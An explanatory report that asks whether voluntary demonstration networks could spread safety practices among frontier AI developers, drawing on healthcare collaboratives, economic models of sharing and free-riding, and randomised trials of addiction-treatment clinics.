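# Do voluntary demonstration networks spread safety practices across AI developers?

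## What a demonstration network does, and how to tell whether it works

A demonstration network is a voluntary group of organisations whose members try a practice in their own operations and show the results to others. The idea began on farms. In 1909 Seaman Knapp, the American usually credited with it, described his aim as placing "a practical object lesson before the farm masses". PLAID (2019), a European project on farm demonstrations, recounts that he worked with farmers on their own land, where the neighbours could watch and copy. Hospitals built similar networks from the late 1980s to improve patient care. Such networks might also spread safety practices among the companies that build the most advanced AI. Nobody has run a controlled study on those companies, so the evidence has to come from other fields and needs careful interpretation.

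A safety practice is a repeatable procedure meant to reduce harm, such as a surgical checklist or a review after every accident. Before releasing a model, an AI developer can test whether it gives real help to someone planning a biological or computer attack. The developer can also protect the model's weights (the numbers it learned in training) from theft, and run filters that catch dangerous requests once the model is in use. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by the evaluation group METR, lists severe-risk evaluations, information security and deployment safeguards among the measures that developers have publicly promised.

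A frontier developer is a company that builds AI models at or near the highest current capability. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind clearly qualify. Meta probably does too, and whether the leading Chinese companies do depends on how far behind a company can be and still count as near. A broader definition includes the companies that signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, sixteen at the Seoul summit in May 2024 and four later. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2025), signatories voluntarily committed to identify red lines for dangerous capabilities and to plan for what happens if a model crosses them. Some companies with published policies, such as Naver and Cohere, are frontier developers only in a loose sense. The count ranges from three to about twenty, which is very few for a statistical study.

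### Learning from peers

Knapp's demonstration farms followed the agriculture department's instructions, so farmers were still learning from experts. EU CAP Network's *On-farm demonstrations for peer-to-peer learning & innovation* (2025) defines peer learning, by contrast, as the mutual sharing and creation of knowledge among people of equal status or experience, each of whom may teach at one moment and learn the next. It favours a series of events over a single visit because participants come to trust one another and hold back less, and each meeting can cover a different stage of adopting a practice. Much of this advice is based on how effective participants and organisers thought the events were, which is weaker evidence than a count of farms that changed their practices.

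Meetings are useful partly because even a good manual leaves things out. In *Collaboration-Based Approaches*, Martin and Dixon-Woods describe a well-known analysis of Xerox photocopier engineers, who still relied on tips and workarounds they swapped over lunch even as their instruction manuals grew longer. Publishing a practice shares only the part that is written down, and the publisher learns nothing in return.

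A regulator can compel organisations and punish them, and a certifier sends an outside assessor to check them against a fixed standard. A network has neither power, though one kind of arrangement can turn into another. British surgeons began voluntarily sending survival figures to their professional society in 1977. National clinical audits of this sort grew, and since 2012 hospitals in England's National Health Service have been contractually required to take part in the main programme. Martin and Dixon-Woods observe that the audits lost some of their collaborative character as they became part of performance management, even though professional bodies still led many of them.

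### How a collaborative runs

The most closely studied demonstration networks are quality-improvement collaboratives, in which teams from several healthcare organisations work on one problem, share measurements and learn from one another, often until a fixed end date. They usually follow the Breakthrough Series model of the Institute for Healthcare Improvement (IHI), an American non-profit that started its first collaboratives in 1995.

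A demonstration network begins by choosing a topic. IHI's *The Breakthrough Series* (2003) sets three conditions for this choice: ordinary practice lags behind the best science, closing the gap would clearly improve results and cut costs, and at least a few organisations have already shown that a large improvement is possible. The third condition matters because a collaborative exists to spread a solution that somebody already has. It is also demanding, and it is unclear how many AI safety practices would meet it.

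IHI then recruits 5 to 15 experts, some researchers and some clinicians who have achieved the improvement in their own wards. They draw up aims, measures and a "change package", a list of specific changes supported by evidence. Organisations apply to join, name a team and commit their senior leaders to supporting it. IHI traditionally accepts every applicant that agrees to the terms, so the members are all organisations that chose to take part.

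The teams usually meet three times in person. At the first learning session, experts do most of the teaching. At the second and third, the teams report what worked, what failed and what got in the way. During the action periods between sessions, each team goes home and tries changes on a small scale. It plans a test, carries it out, studies the figures, then keeps, adjusts or drops the change and starts again. The teams keep in touch through conference calls and visits to other sites.

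Throughout the programme, each team plots its measures over time on a run chart and submits a monthly report that the whole collaborative can read. IHI says visible monthly targets help to maintain peer pressure, so members receive more than information. The programme lasts 6 to 15 months, involves 12 to 160 teams, and ends with presentations to organisations that did not take part.

Other collaboratives have no end date. The Vermont Oxford Network, which works on the care of newborns, has run since the late 1980s and now involves more than 1,200 hospitals. Its members submit data to a common database with standard definitions and get back confidential reports that adjust for how sick their patients were. This is a sounder basis for measurement than each team's own chart, since Martin and Dixon-Woods note that the run charts in Breakthrough collaboratives are not always of good quality. They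 add that most published studies report following the IHI template but seldom specify how, which makes it hard to know which component produced any improvement.

### From hearing of a practice to reducing harm

A network can succeed at one stage and fail at the next. An organisation first hears of a practice, and then it may adopt it, meaning that it decides to use it. Implementation is using the practice fully and routinely, and harm can fall only after that. In an example from IHI's *How to Improve*, staff implement a new form by making it standard, removing the old one from the department, and rewriting the manuals and the training for newcomers. A hospital that has only tried or announced the form has not implemented it.

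Organisations drop out throughout this process. *Implementing integrated services in routine behavioral health care* reports that 52.2% of the organisations one trial assigned to a support programme of coaching calls and meetings did not follow it closely enough to get the full benefit. Quanbeck, Gustafson and colleagues (2011) describe the longer-run problem in *Disseminating quality improvement*: "Organizations adopt many changes, but sustain few". If 60 of 100 members adopt a practice and half of those implement it, a survey that asks about adoption will count 60 members when only 30 are using the practice.

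Whether adopting a practice reduces harm depends on the practice as much as on the network, since a network could efficiently spread a useless test. Hospitals can check whether a practice reduces infections because infections are common enough to count every month. AI developers mostly cannot do a similar check because the severe harms their practices aim to prevent are rare or have not happened. A study of AI developers could therefore probably measure only whether they implemented the practices.

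Diffusion, the spread of a practice from organisations that use it to organisations that do not, can happen among a network's members or extend to outsiders. Collaboratives usually measure spread among members. Spread to outsiders matters more if the danger lies with laggards, the organisations whose safety practice is well behind that of their peers, because they may be the last to join anything voluntary. A network has to reach them deliberately. The final presentations of a Breakthrough collaborative try to do this, and the *Progress Update* from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, proposes a pilot for sharing information with non-members.

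### Why improvement among members proves little

IHI's first collaborative aimed to cut caesarean rates by 30% within a year. By IHI's count, 15% of the participating organisations cut their rates by 25% or more, and half cut them by 10 to 25%. IHI gives no figures for hospitals that stayed out, so nobody can tell how much of the fall was a network effect, meaning change that would not have happened without the network.

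An invented example shows how much this can matter. One group of hospitals joins an infection-control network, and a similar group does not. The figures are infections per 1,000 patient-days.

| | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Members | 5.0 | 3.0 | −2.0 |
| Non-members | 5.0 | 3.5 | −1.5 |
| Difference between the changes | | | −0.5 |

Members had a reduction of 2.0, while non-members improved by 1.5 without the network. The difference-in-differences estimate of the network's effect is the members' change minus the non-members' change, (3.0 − 5.0) − (3.5 − 5.0) = −0.5. This is a quarter of the size of the estimate from a before-and-after comparison of members alone.

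The 1.5 is the background trend, improvement that would have happened anyway. It tends to be large in the cases that interest evaluators. Chen, Hemming and colleagues (2015), in *Secular trends and evaluation of complex interventions*, call it a "rising tide". Public alarm about a problem prompts the new programme and the study of it, but also pushes everyone else to act. One of their cases is a Boston hospital that redesigned its surgical care to send patients home sooner. Stays became much shorter, but they also shortened at neighbouring hospitals without the programme. The decline had started before the programme at both the hospital and its neighbours, and the average American hospital stay fell from 9.1 days in 1990 to 7.0 in 1999.

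The same paper covers a collaborative of HIV clinics that used the Breakthrough model. The share of patients whose virus was under control rose from 41% to 52% in participating clinics and from 44% to 50% in comparison clinics. The participating clinics' before-and-after gain was 11 percentage points, but the difference-in-differences between the two groups was only 5 points, too small to distinguish from chance (p = 0.18). Even that estimate is uncertain, because only 25 of the 40 comparison clinics supplied enough data.

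Subtraction works only under certain conditions. *Difference-in-Differences for Health Policy and Practice* (Feng, Ganguli and colleagues, 2025) lists three: without the programme, both groups would have changed by the same amount on average; the programme had no effect before it began; and it had no effect on the comparison group. Any of these conditions can fail in a voluntary network.

Selection means that members and non-members already differed before anyone joined. If members only started with lower infection rates, the subtraction removes that difference. But if they joined because their managers were already determined to improve, they would have improved faster than non-members even without the network, and the estimate includes that extra improvement in the network's effect.

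Regression to the mean is a subtler version. Hospitals often join after a bad year, and a bad year is usually followed by a better one. Suppose the members' long-run rate was 4.5 and bad luck raised it to 5.0 that year. Then 0.5 of their fall would have happened without the network, and the network's share in the example drops to zero. This is why Columbia Public Health's *Difference-in-Difference Estimation* requires that the outcome at the start did not determine who got the programme.

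New regulation can similarly distort a comparison between members and non-members. This happens if a rule applies only to large organisations and those organisations are also the members, which could easily be the case for an AI law with a size threshold. The effects of a rule that binds everyone equally will at least roughly cancel out.

All of these can make a network look better than it is, but leakage, in which non-members copy what members have shown, makes it look worse. Suppose 0.4 of the non-members' improvement came from such copying. The true background trend was then 1.1, and the network lowered infections by 0.9 among members and by 0.4 among outsiders. The difference-in-differences estimate is still 0.5, because the standard method subtracts the outsiders' gain from the members' gain, even though helping outsiders is half the purpose of a demonstration network.

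Chen and colleagues suggest ways to distinguish leakage from a rising tide. A rising tide also improves organisations with no connection to the study, and it may start before the programme does. Leakage can only happen after the programme starts, and it should leave evidence, such as comparison sites using materials that came from members. They caution that if members and non-members improve equally on a rising tide, the programme was probably not worth its cost there, but it might still work somewhere that nothing else was changing.

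### What each kind of study can show

A cluster-randomised trial randomly assigns whole organisations, rather than individuals, to treatment or comparison. This deals with selection and regression to the mean, and it exposes both groups to the same trends and laws. It does not stop leakage, and the organisations are usually volunteers, so the result may not hold for those that would never sign up. It also needs many organisations. Quanbeck and colleagues calculated that their trial in American addiction treatment needed 200 programmes to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 3.2 days in waiting time. A trial with twenty AI developers would be far less precise.

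What a trial can show also depends on what the comparison group receives. In the same trial, every programme received an identical web-based kit, along with monthly group calls, an individual coach, face-to-face learning sessions, or all three. This design can show whether meeting peers works better than having a coach, but not whether either works better than the kit alone, because no arm had only the kit.

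In a stepped-wedge trial, every organisation eventually joins the programme, and only the order is randomised. More organisations are in the programme in later periods, so a background trend can look like an effect of the programme unless the analysis adjusts for time. *Analysis of cluster randomised stepped wedge trials with repeated cross-sectional samples* gives an example in which this adjustment turned a small apparent benefit into a possible harm, though the uncertainty was wide enough to include either.

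When organisations were not randomly assigned to a network, researchers can compare how members and non-members change over time, a method called difference-in-differences. The estimate is only as credible as the assumption that the two groups would have followed parallel trends without the network. Several years of earlier data help show whether the groups were already diverging, but they cannot prove that assumption. Feng and colleagues reviewed 42 recent medical papers that used the method and found that 28 relied on conventional tests of earlier trends, while none calculated whether its test had enough data to detect a divergence. Even a sound estimate covers only the organisations that joined, so it does not show how the network would affect a laggard forced to join.

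Repeated measurements from members alone can show a sudden change when the network starts, but anything else that happened at that time could explain the change equally well. A public record of which companies adopted a practice, and when, shows the order of events but not why the companies adopted it.

Case histories and interviews cannot measure the size of an effect, but they can show whether the network did what it planned and where the process from hearing about a practice to implementing it failed. For this reason, Portela, Pronovost and colleagues (2015) argue in *How to study improvement interventions* that trials should include such work. A study's design affects its result as well as its precision. Martin and Dixon-Woods cite a 2018 review of 64 studies of collaboratives in which randomised studies were less likely to report a positive outcome than those with weaker designs.

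## Theory: when rivals share, copy or free-ride

Hospitals in different cities probably lose little by showing one another how they cut infections, but AI developers compete for many of the same customers and researchers. Their staff also cannot spend the time they use to run a safety test on the next model. Economists have modelled how such rivals decide whether to try a new practice, report the result, or keep a promise that costs them money. They did not design these models for demonstration networks, but the models help identify which network features ought to matter.

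### Who pays for the test

Knowledge is hard to finance because one organisation can use it without leaving less for others, and once it is public, nobody can easily stop outsiders from using it. This encourages free-riding, which means benefiting from others' testing, sharing or good reputation without contributing.

Suppose five developers could all use the results of a new safety test. The test costs 10 to run, and the results are worth 4 to each developer. A developer that runs it alone loses 6, so none does, even though the five together would come out 10 ahead. If they split the cost, each pays 2 and comes out 2 ahead.

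Each also has a reason to back out. If one withdraws and the other four go ahead, it pays nothing and gains 4, while the four pay 2.5 each and come out 1.5 ahead. If a second withdraws, the remaining three pay 3.33 each and come out 0.67 ahead. Two would not go ahead, because each would pay 5 for a benefit of 4. A group of three can therefore be stable while the other two free-ride, because each of the three knows that the test will not happen if it leaves.

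*The Prospects for Industry Self-Regulation of Environmental Externalities* (Lenox, 2003) describes a similar result by Segerson and Dawson. Some firms may stay in a voluntary programme because they fear it will collapse without them, as long as membership is less of a burden than the regulation or public pressure they would otherwise face. So a network with free-riders has not necessarily failed.

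A developer will run the test alone if doing so teaches it something it could not learn from reading the results, and that extra knowledge is worth more than 6. The arithmetic also changes if somebody has already found the solutions, as in IHI's collaboratives, which spread existing ones. A network of AI developers would probably have to discover more of them itself.

### Giving up too early

*Strategic Experimentation with Exponential Bandits* (Keller, Rady and Cripps, 2005) models the decision to keep trying something uncertain, such as when health authorities decide how many patients should get a new drug. Each player divides its effort between a safe option, with a known payoff s, and a new one that is either good for everyone or bad for everyone. The new option yields nothing if it is bad, but if it is good it produces successes at random, at rate λ, with an average payoff g that is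 higher than s. The discount rate r measures how quickly future payoffs lose value.

All the players see one another's trials and results, so they share a belief p, the probability that the new option is good. Trials without a success lower p, and a single success raises it to 1. One agent stops trying when p falls to

rs / (rg + λ(g − s))

and N agents that cooperate to maximise their average payoff stop at

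rs / (rg + Nλ(g − s)).

Keller and colleagues write these with r/λ as a single term, but the expressions are equivalent.

With s = 1, g = 2, r = 0.1 and λ = 0.5, a lone developer gives up when its belief that the new practice is good falls to 0.1/0.7, or about 0.14. Five developers that cooperate continue until 0.1/2.7, or about 0.04. Both persist well below 0.5, the point at which the new practice stops looking better in the short run, because one success would bring benefits for years. The group persists longer because any member's success benefits all five. If everyone starts from even odds and the practice is in fact good, the lone developer will give up on it one time in 6, and the group one time in 26.

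Independent agents stop too early because each bears the full cost of its own trials but counts only its own benefit. Near the point where a group acting together would stop, one more trial gives each of the five developers a benefit of about a fifth of the trial's cost. The five benefits together just cover the cost, but a single developer's benefit falls far short of it. Keller and colleagues prove that when independent players all follow the same strategy, they stop at the same level of belief as a single player would, however many of them there are.

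They also slow down long before that. With the numbers above, the paper's formula implies that each of the five puts in only about 5% of full effort when the belief is 0.3. A lone developer would still put in full effort at that point, so the five together learn at roughly a quarter of the lone developer's speed.

The players in this model already have a perfect network, in which everyone sees every result immediately and freely. Showing results is therefore not enough and can even make waiting more attractive, so members also need a reason to keep trying. Keller and colleagues find that the group learns faster when players take turns as the pioneer and share the burden more equally. IHI's monthly reports may serve a similar purpose, since a team that only waits for the others has nothing to report.

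An earlier model by Bolton and Harris (1999) gives more reason for hope. In it, a pioneer may persist for longer because its results can encourage others to try, and their results then help the pioneer. According to *Strategic experimentation with Poisson bandits* (2010), this happens only if the pioneer's trials make others more likely to return to the new option and what they do next is valuable to the pioneer. The effect disappears in the 2005 model because one success settles the question. Safety practices are probably closer to the 1999 model, since a test that works on one company's AI may still need checking on another's.

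Scarce evidence is a problem even for a group that cooperates fully. If λ falls from 0.5 to 0.05, so that successes come a tenth as often, the lone developer gives up when the probability that the practice is good falls to 0.40, and the five cooperating developers give up at 0.22. A practice meant to prevent rare disasters may seldom produce a clear success, so developers could abandon it while it still has a fair chance of being good.

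### Whether to tell a competitor

Real companies can hide their results. *Strategic communication in exponential bandit problems* (Marlats and Ménager, 2011) extends the 2005 model to cases where passing on information is costly, including one where players must pay to show others what they did and found. Sharing a useful result may also help a rival win customers.

Economists have also modelled conversations between competitors. In one model, two firms take turns offering ideas that cut the cost of their product. A firm that hears an idea has a probability q of improving on it, and each new idea is worth a fraction β of the one before. The firms compete for a share θ of their customers, and each has the rest of its customers to itself.

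Call the value of the idea in hand 1. A firm that keeps it secret earns the full 1, because it can now undercut its rival on the contested customers. If it shares the idea, both firms have the same costs, and price competition wipes out the profit on those customers. But the rival may return with an improvement, on which the first firm may improve again. The expected value of the whole chain is 1 + qβ + (qβ)² + …, or 1/(1 − qβ), and the firm earns it only on the uncontested share, 1 − θ. Sharing therefore pays when

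(1 − θ)/(1 − qβ) ≥ 1, which simplifies to qβ ≥ θ.

With q = 0.5 and β = 0.95, the firms keep talking as long as they compete for no more than 47.5% of their customers. Above that, each does better by keeping quiet. Sharing lasts only while each firm expects something useful back and its rival needs the shared idea to produce the next one. If the rival would have had its next idea anyway, a firm loses nothing by misleading it, and honest exchange breaks down.

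The incentive is even weaker when a firm considers telling a third company, because it would give away everything it had developed with its first partner in the hope of one further improvement. If neighbouring firms compete for 10% of their customers and the other numbers stay the same, a firm will pass on a package of six ideas but not a package of seven. Rough ideas can therefore spread widely while well-developed ones stay in small groups. In an AI network, general recommendations might reach everyone while the details needed to carry them out stay between two or three companies, and counting published documents would not show this difference.

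### The label and the shared reputation

Safety differs from ordinary cost-cutting because a rival's accident can hurt everyone in the industry. King, Lenox and Barnett call this a "reputation commons". *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors* (Barnett and King, 2008) explains that customers, regulators and campaigners often cannot tell careful firms from careless ones, so they punish both. The paper cites a study in which one drug company's recall lowered the value of a portfolio of 50 rivals' shares by 1%. In the same study, when Ford or Chrysler recalled cars, General Motors lost more than the company that issued the recall.

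A shared reputation gives a careful firm a reason to help a careless competitor, even if the careful firm learns nothing useful in return. It also lets firms outside the network benefit from the good name its members earn. *Weak links and the management of reputational interdependencies* argues that industry reputation increasingly behaves like a "weak link" public good, where the worst contributor sets the level for everyone. Suppose five developers have safety scores of 9, 9, 8, 8 and 3, and the public judges the industry by the 3. Raising a 9 to a 10 would not improve the shared reputation. The leaders would do better to help the developer that scored 3, but they cannot make it join a voluntary network.

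One remedy is to give members something that outsiders cannot have. In *Green Clubs*, Potoski and Prakash (2013) treat voluntary environmental programmes as clubs whose members can use a label that signals good conduct. But poor performers may join to get the label. Lenox points out that membership can work as a kind of insurance, for example by giving a company evidence in court that it was not wilfully negligent. A firm with a bad record has the most to gain from this protection if nobody checks what it does after joining. The label then becomes less valuable to careful firms, and some of them may stay out and improve on their own.

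Potoski and Prakash identify three ways to limit shirking: outside audits, public disclosure and sanctions. These cost money, and strict standards may attract fewer members. With at most about twenty AI developers to recruit, a demanding network might attract only the few that already behave well. If a network admits everyone, customers learn little from membership about which developers are ahead on safety. *Green Clubs* (van 't Veld and Kotchen, 2010) analyses this trade-off formally, comparing programmes sponsored by governments, industry and environmental groups.

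How much a demonstration helps also depends on why a member fails to do what it promised. Potoski and Prakash distinguish firms that calculate they can get away with it from firms that lack the staff or knowledge to comply, a common problem for small firms. A demonstration can help a company that does not know how to run a test, but it will do much less for one that knows how and would rather not. Audits and the threat of expulsion are better suited to that second case.

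### Three types of safety knowledge

*Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025) lists many things AI developers could do together, from sharing incident reports to pooling computing power or agreeing to pause development. Developers' incentives to do these things vary so much that it helps to sort safety knowledge by what a developer gives up by sharing or using it.

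Threat information includes new tricks for getting past a model's safeguards and signs that someone is trying to steal its weights. Sending a warning usually takes little effort, and the receiver can act on it quickly. The warning gives a rival little commercial advantage, and the sender benefits if it prevents an accident that would damage the whole industry. The main deterrents to sharing are probably embarrassment and the danger that a detailed warning will help an attacker.

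Practices that take time or money are different, because lack of knowledge is rarely the main obstacle. A developer may know how to run three more months of tests but fear that a rival will release first. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019) describes the possible result as a race to the bottom. One company cuts its safety spending to move faster, the others cut theirs to keep up, and they all end up with riskier products and in much the same order as before.

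An invented example shows what a network could change. The figures are the payoffs to one developer.

| | Rival tests | Rival skips the test |
|---|---|---|
| Developer tests | 4 | 0 |
| Developer skips the test | 3 | 1 |

If the developer thinks its rival will test with probability t, testing is worth 4t and skipping is worth 3t + (1 − t), so testing is better when t is above one half. A network could raise t above that level just by letting each company see that the other is testing. But if the reward for skipping while the rival tests rises from 3 to 5, skipping is worth 4t + 1. That is always more than 4t, so in a single round the developer does better by skipping, however much it trusts its rival to test.

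Askell and colleagues list five factors that favour cooperation. One is trust, the t in this example. The others are changes to the four payoffs: a larger gain when both companies cooperate, a smaller loss for a company that cooperates alone, a smaller reward for exploiting a rival's restraint, and a worse outcome when both defect. Customers, liability law and regulation can change these payoffs. A network mostly affects trust, but it has more influence when developers deal with each other repeatedly. A developer that skips a test this year may expect its rivals to skip theirs next year, but this deters it only if rivals can see that it skipped the test.

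Knowing more about a rival can also be harmful. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams racing to build the first very powerful AI, each of which can skimp on safety to finish sooner. In the model, more teams and more enmity between them can increase the danger, especially if taking risks counts for more than skill. The danger also grows as the teams know more about one another. Askell and colleagues note the related result that a front-runner takes more risks when it has a close competitor. A network that reveals how near its members are to a breakthrough could therefore make the race more dangerous, even if one that reveals only their safety work makes it safer.

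How far this applies depends on how much developers gain by being first. Askell and colleagues acknowledge that companies that enter a market later often do well, partly by learning from the leader's research, and that AI development may be a contest with no finishing line. If being first is worth little, developers have less reason to cut safety, and a network can spread safety practices more easily.

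The remaining type is practices that reveal capability when they are shared. A detailed test of whether a model can help with biological weapons can reveal what the model can do, and a method that makes a model safer may also make it more useful. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of reinforcement learning from human feedback, a way of training models on people's judgements of their answers, which improved both safety and performance. The paper is about rival states, but a company has similar reasons not to help a competitor catch up.

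Bucknall and colleagues think that shared protocols and verification methods may be safer areas for cooperation. They recall that in the early 1960s the United States gave the Soviet Union basic designs for devices that prevent unauthorised nuclear detonation. The devices were simple enough to explain without revealing sensitive information about the weapons. Similarly, an AI developer could explain how it runs a test but keep the score private. This would help others copy the procedure, though they would learn less about whether it worked.

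### Predictions that data can test

If free-riding on trials is a serious problem, members that only receive each other's results should try fewer unproven practices than members that have each agreed to run a trial. If a network increased the number of trials without requiring them, that would be evidence that encouragement or peer pressure is stronger than the temptation to wait for others' results.

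The model of conversations predicts that firms share less when they compete for more of the same customers. Experiments can test this by varying which firms meet. The model also predicts that general advice will spread further than detailed know-how. To test this, researchers would need to check what recipients can do, because two companies may endorse the same recommendation when only one has the instructions to carry it out.

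Members of clubs that never audit or expel anyone should start out no better than non-members and improve no faster, as Lenox reports for the American chemical industry's programme. Clubs with real checks should attract better performers or help their existing members improve. If members of unchecked clubs regularly improved much more than similar outsiders, the theory would be understating the influence of professional norms and the desire to do good work.

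AI developers will probably share threat information earliest and with the least outside pressure. Costly practices will probably spread when a law, customers or a rival's visible commitment makes them worth adopting. Developers will probably share mostly outlines of practices that reveal their capabilities. The clearest evidence against this would be a costly practice that spread through a network without any of those outside pressures.

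A major accident should make both members and non-members more careful, because it damages the reputation they share. Many developers may join the network around the same time, which would make the network look responsible for improvements that the accident caused.

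## Randomised trials of hospital and clinic collaboratives

Random assignment guards against this mistake, and researchers have used it to study collaboratives of hospitals and clinics. Most of these trials tested the collaborative as a whole, so they cannot show whether members learned from one another or from the experts who ran it. One large American trial tested the components of a collaborative separately.

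### Testing the parts separately

NIATx, founded in 2003 as the Network for the Improvement of Addiction Treatment, began with 39 American treatment agencies that wanted to admit patients faster and keep them in treatment longer. The early results were good, but they came from a select group of agencies and an expensive mix of services, according to the later trial's registry entry, University of Wisconsin, Madison's *Evaluating Improvement Strategies in Addiction Treatment (NIATx 200)*. The organisers wanted to know whether more typical clinics would also improve, and which services they could leave out.

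Researchers recruited 201 clinics in Massachusetts, Michigan, New York, Oregon and Washington for the NIATx 200 trial. They randomly assigned 49 to monthly group calls, 54 to learning sessions, 50 to individual coaching and 48 to all three. Every clinic spent six months on waiting times, six on keeping patients in treatment and six on admissions. All chose from the same list of practices, such as opening for walk-in patients or reminding people about their next appointment.

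Staff from different clinics used the group calls to discuss their progress and take advice from one another and from experts. The learning sessions were three conferences, each lasting a day or a day and a half. Coaching gave each clinic its own expert in process improvement, who visited once and then phoned every month.

The clinics had plenty of room to improve. Counselor Magazine's *Calls for Help* (2015) reports that researchers phoned every clinic each month to ask for its next available appointment. At the start, the average wait was 7.26 days and the longest was 38. Over the whole study, nearly half of first calls went to voicemail or went unanswered. The trial's main measure was the time from a patient's first contact to the first treatment, which was probably longer than the wait for an appointment.

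| Support | Clinics | Hours of contact offered | Waiting time | New patients per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monthly group calls | 49 | 18 | No clear change | No clear change |
| Learning sessions | 54 | 34.5 | −3.5 days | No clear change |
| Individual coaching | 50 | 22 | −4.6 days | +19.5% |
| All three | 48 | 74.5 | −4.7 days | +8.9% |

No group improved on the planned measure of retention, the share of patients who stayed from the first treatment session to the fourth. Ford and Gilson (2021), in *Influence of participation in a quality improvement collaborative on staff perceptions*, describe an exploratory analysis that also accounted for patients who dropped out before their first session. In that analysis, every group improved except the one with only group calls. This is weaker evidence than the planned comparison, because researchers who explore several measures are more likely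 to find one that improved by chance.

Coaching alone cost $2,878 per clinic, and the combination of all three services cost $7,930. Each day taken off the average wait therefore cost about $630 with coaching and $1,690 with the combination. These figures cover what a state agency would spend to run the programme but not the clinics' staff time, which Quanbeck and colleagues did not have the budget to measure. Clinics in the combination group could attend more than three times as many hours as those with only a coach, so including staff time would probably make coaching look even more cost-effective.

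### How much peers taught one another

The group calls were the closest thing in the trial to a simple peer network, and they produced no detectable improvement. Contact time does not explain this, since coaching offered 22 hours, only four more than the calls. Gustafson, Quanbeck and colleagues concluded in *NIATx200* (2011) that coaching was the key element because both of the most successful groups received it.

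This is discouraging for any network that consists mainly of regular calls. Calls are cheap and take little time, so busy AI companies would probably find them the easiest format to accept.

Coaches led the calls and combined discussion between clinics with instruction, according to *Adaptation of the Grasha Riechman Student Learning Style Survey*. No group in the trial learned from peers alone, so the calls' failure does not show that peers teach one another nothing. The failure is more striking in one way, though, because it occurred despite expert guidance.

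Coaches also passed on what other clinics had learned and could put a clinic in touch with others that had already dealt with the same problem. Quanbeck and colleagues illustrate this with a clinic that reads a case study on the trial's website about replacing appointments with walk-in hours. Its coach explains how the other clinic did it, including what data it collected and how it trained its staff. The clinic then invites the first three callers on a Monday to come in the next morning. One of them has to work, so the clinic adds walk-in hours at the end of the day and tries again with five callers. Within three weeks, with the coach's help, it is taking walk-ins routinely.

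There is more evidence that the learning sessions helped than that the calls did. Clinics that attended the sessions cut waiting times by 3.5 days, 1.1 days less than clinics with a coach. The trial was designed to detect differences of 3.2 days, so it could not reliably detect a gap that small. Coaching had a clearer effect on admissions. The learning sessions also included much expert teaching, so their success may not be due to peers either.

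*Using Bayes factors for testing hypotheses about intervention effectiveness in addictions research* (Beard, Dienes and colleagues, 2016) lists estimates from the trial with their standard errors, which measure statistical uncertainty. Its figures for waiting time differ somewhat from those in the table, probably because they cover a different period. By its estimates, waiting time fell by 4.9 days with coaching and 3.1 days with learning sessions, rose by 0.2 days with group calls, and fell by 6.2 days with all three.

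If the errors in each group are independent, these figures imply the following differences:

| Comparison | Extra reduction in waiting time | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| All three, compared with group calls | 6.4 days | 0.7 to 12.1 |
| Coaching, compared with group calls | 5.1 days | −0.5 to 10.7 |
| Coaching, compared with learning sessions | 1.7 days | −3.7 to 7.1 |

Gustafson and colleagues, who had the full data, report that coaching and the combination both did significantly better than monthly group calls. Coaching is therefore probably better than the calls, but it is much less certain that coaching shortens waits more than meeting in person does.

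Beard and colleagues also calculated a Bayes factor, which compares how well two hypotheses predict the data. Their main estimate was 0.2, meaning that the observed result was about five times as likely if the calls had no effect as if they had a benefit of the expected size. But that calculation allowed for large benefits, on a scale of 10.6 days. With a scale of 5 days, the factor was 0.4, which is conventionally inconclusive, so the calls may have had a small benefit that the trial did not detect.

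NIATx 200 also had no untreated group. Monthly calls were already open to the public through another NIATx scheme, so the researchers used them as the comparison. The 4.6-day reduction with coaching is a change over time, so part of it could be a background trend. If the calls had no effect, the lack of change in that group suggests that the trend was close to zero and that coaching caused most of the reduction. But if waits were growing everywhere and the calls held them steady, both calls and coaching were more effective than the measured changes suggest.

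Gustafson and colleagues found that improvement varied less among clinics with all three services than among those with only a coach, which suggests that peers may add something to coaching. If meeting other clinics helps the weakest ones keep up, an average would hide much of the benefit. The trial was not designed to test this, but it would matter for a network meant to help members that lag behind.

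The participating clinics were not typical laggards. Quanbeck and colleagues recruited about 30 clinics in each state fairly easily, then struggled to find more, and the later recruits were less enthusiastic. Only three of the 201 clinics were run for profit. The results are therefore most relevant to willing organisations with fairly weak commercial reasons to hide what they know.

### Comparing members with clinics on a waiting list

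A later trial in Washington State did have a group that received no support at first. The state wrote to 468 addiction treatment providers, and 53 volunteered. Researchers randomly assigned 25 organisations to a year of NIATx support and put 24 on a waiting list. The support consisted of a coach's visit, individual and group calls, and two learning sessions. It was meant to help the organisations treat addiction and mental illness together, which most did not do at the start.

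Evaluators scored each organisation from 1 to 5 without knowing which group it was in. The average score rose from 3.07 to 3.83 in the supported group and from 2.53 to 3.18 on the waiting list. The gains were 0.76 and 0.64 respectively, and the difference of 0.12 could easily be due to chance. A study of the supported organisations alone would have reported the 0.76 gain, which is more than six times the difference between the groups.

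*Implementing integrated services in routine behavioral health care* gives two likely reasons why the waiting-list group did so well. Washington had announced that it would require providers to integrate these services, so both groups were preparing for the same rule. Both also received a written report on their strengths, weaknesses and scores after the first inspection. The rule and the report may have produced most of the improvement that would otherwise be credited to a network.

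The supported group did improve significantly more on one of the seven parts of the score, the general environment for patients, but that part includes easy changes such as displaying brochures. The result is also weak evidence because seven parts were tested. If the seven results were independent, a programme with no effect would have about a 30% chance of producing at least one significant result.

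The paper's conclusion that NIATx is effective is nevertheless based on the 11 organisations that took a full part in the programme, which gained 0.45 more than those on the waiting list. Leaving out the others brings back the selection effect that random assignment had removed, because organisations able to complete a demanding programme may be better at changing in general. Fewer of these 11 were in areas short of health workers, and more had used NIATx methods before.

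Simple arithmetic also suggests that 0.45 is too high. If the support helped those 11 organisations and did nothing for the other 14, a benefit of 0.45 for each of the 11 would have raised the average of all 25 by 0.20. The actual difference between the groups was 0.12, which would mean a gain of about 0.27 for each of the 11. The paper reports that a formal statistical method for this problem gave results similar to its own estimate, but the comparison of the full groups still cannot rule out an effect of zero.

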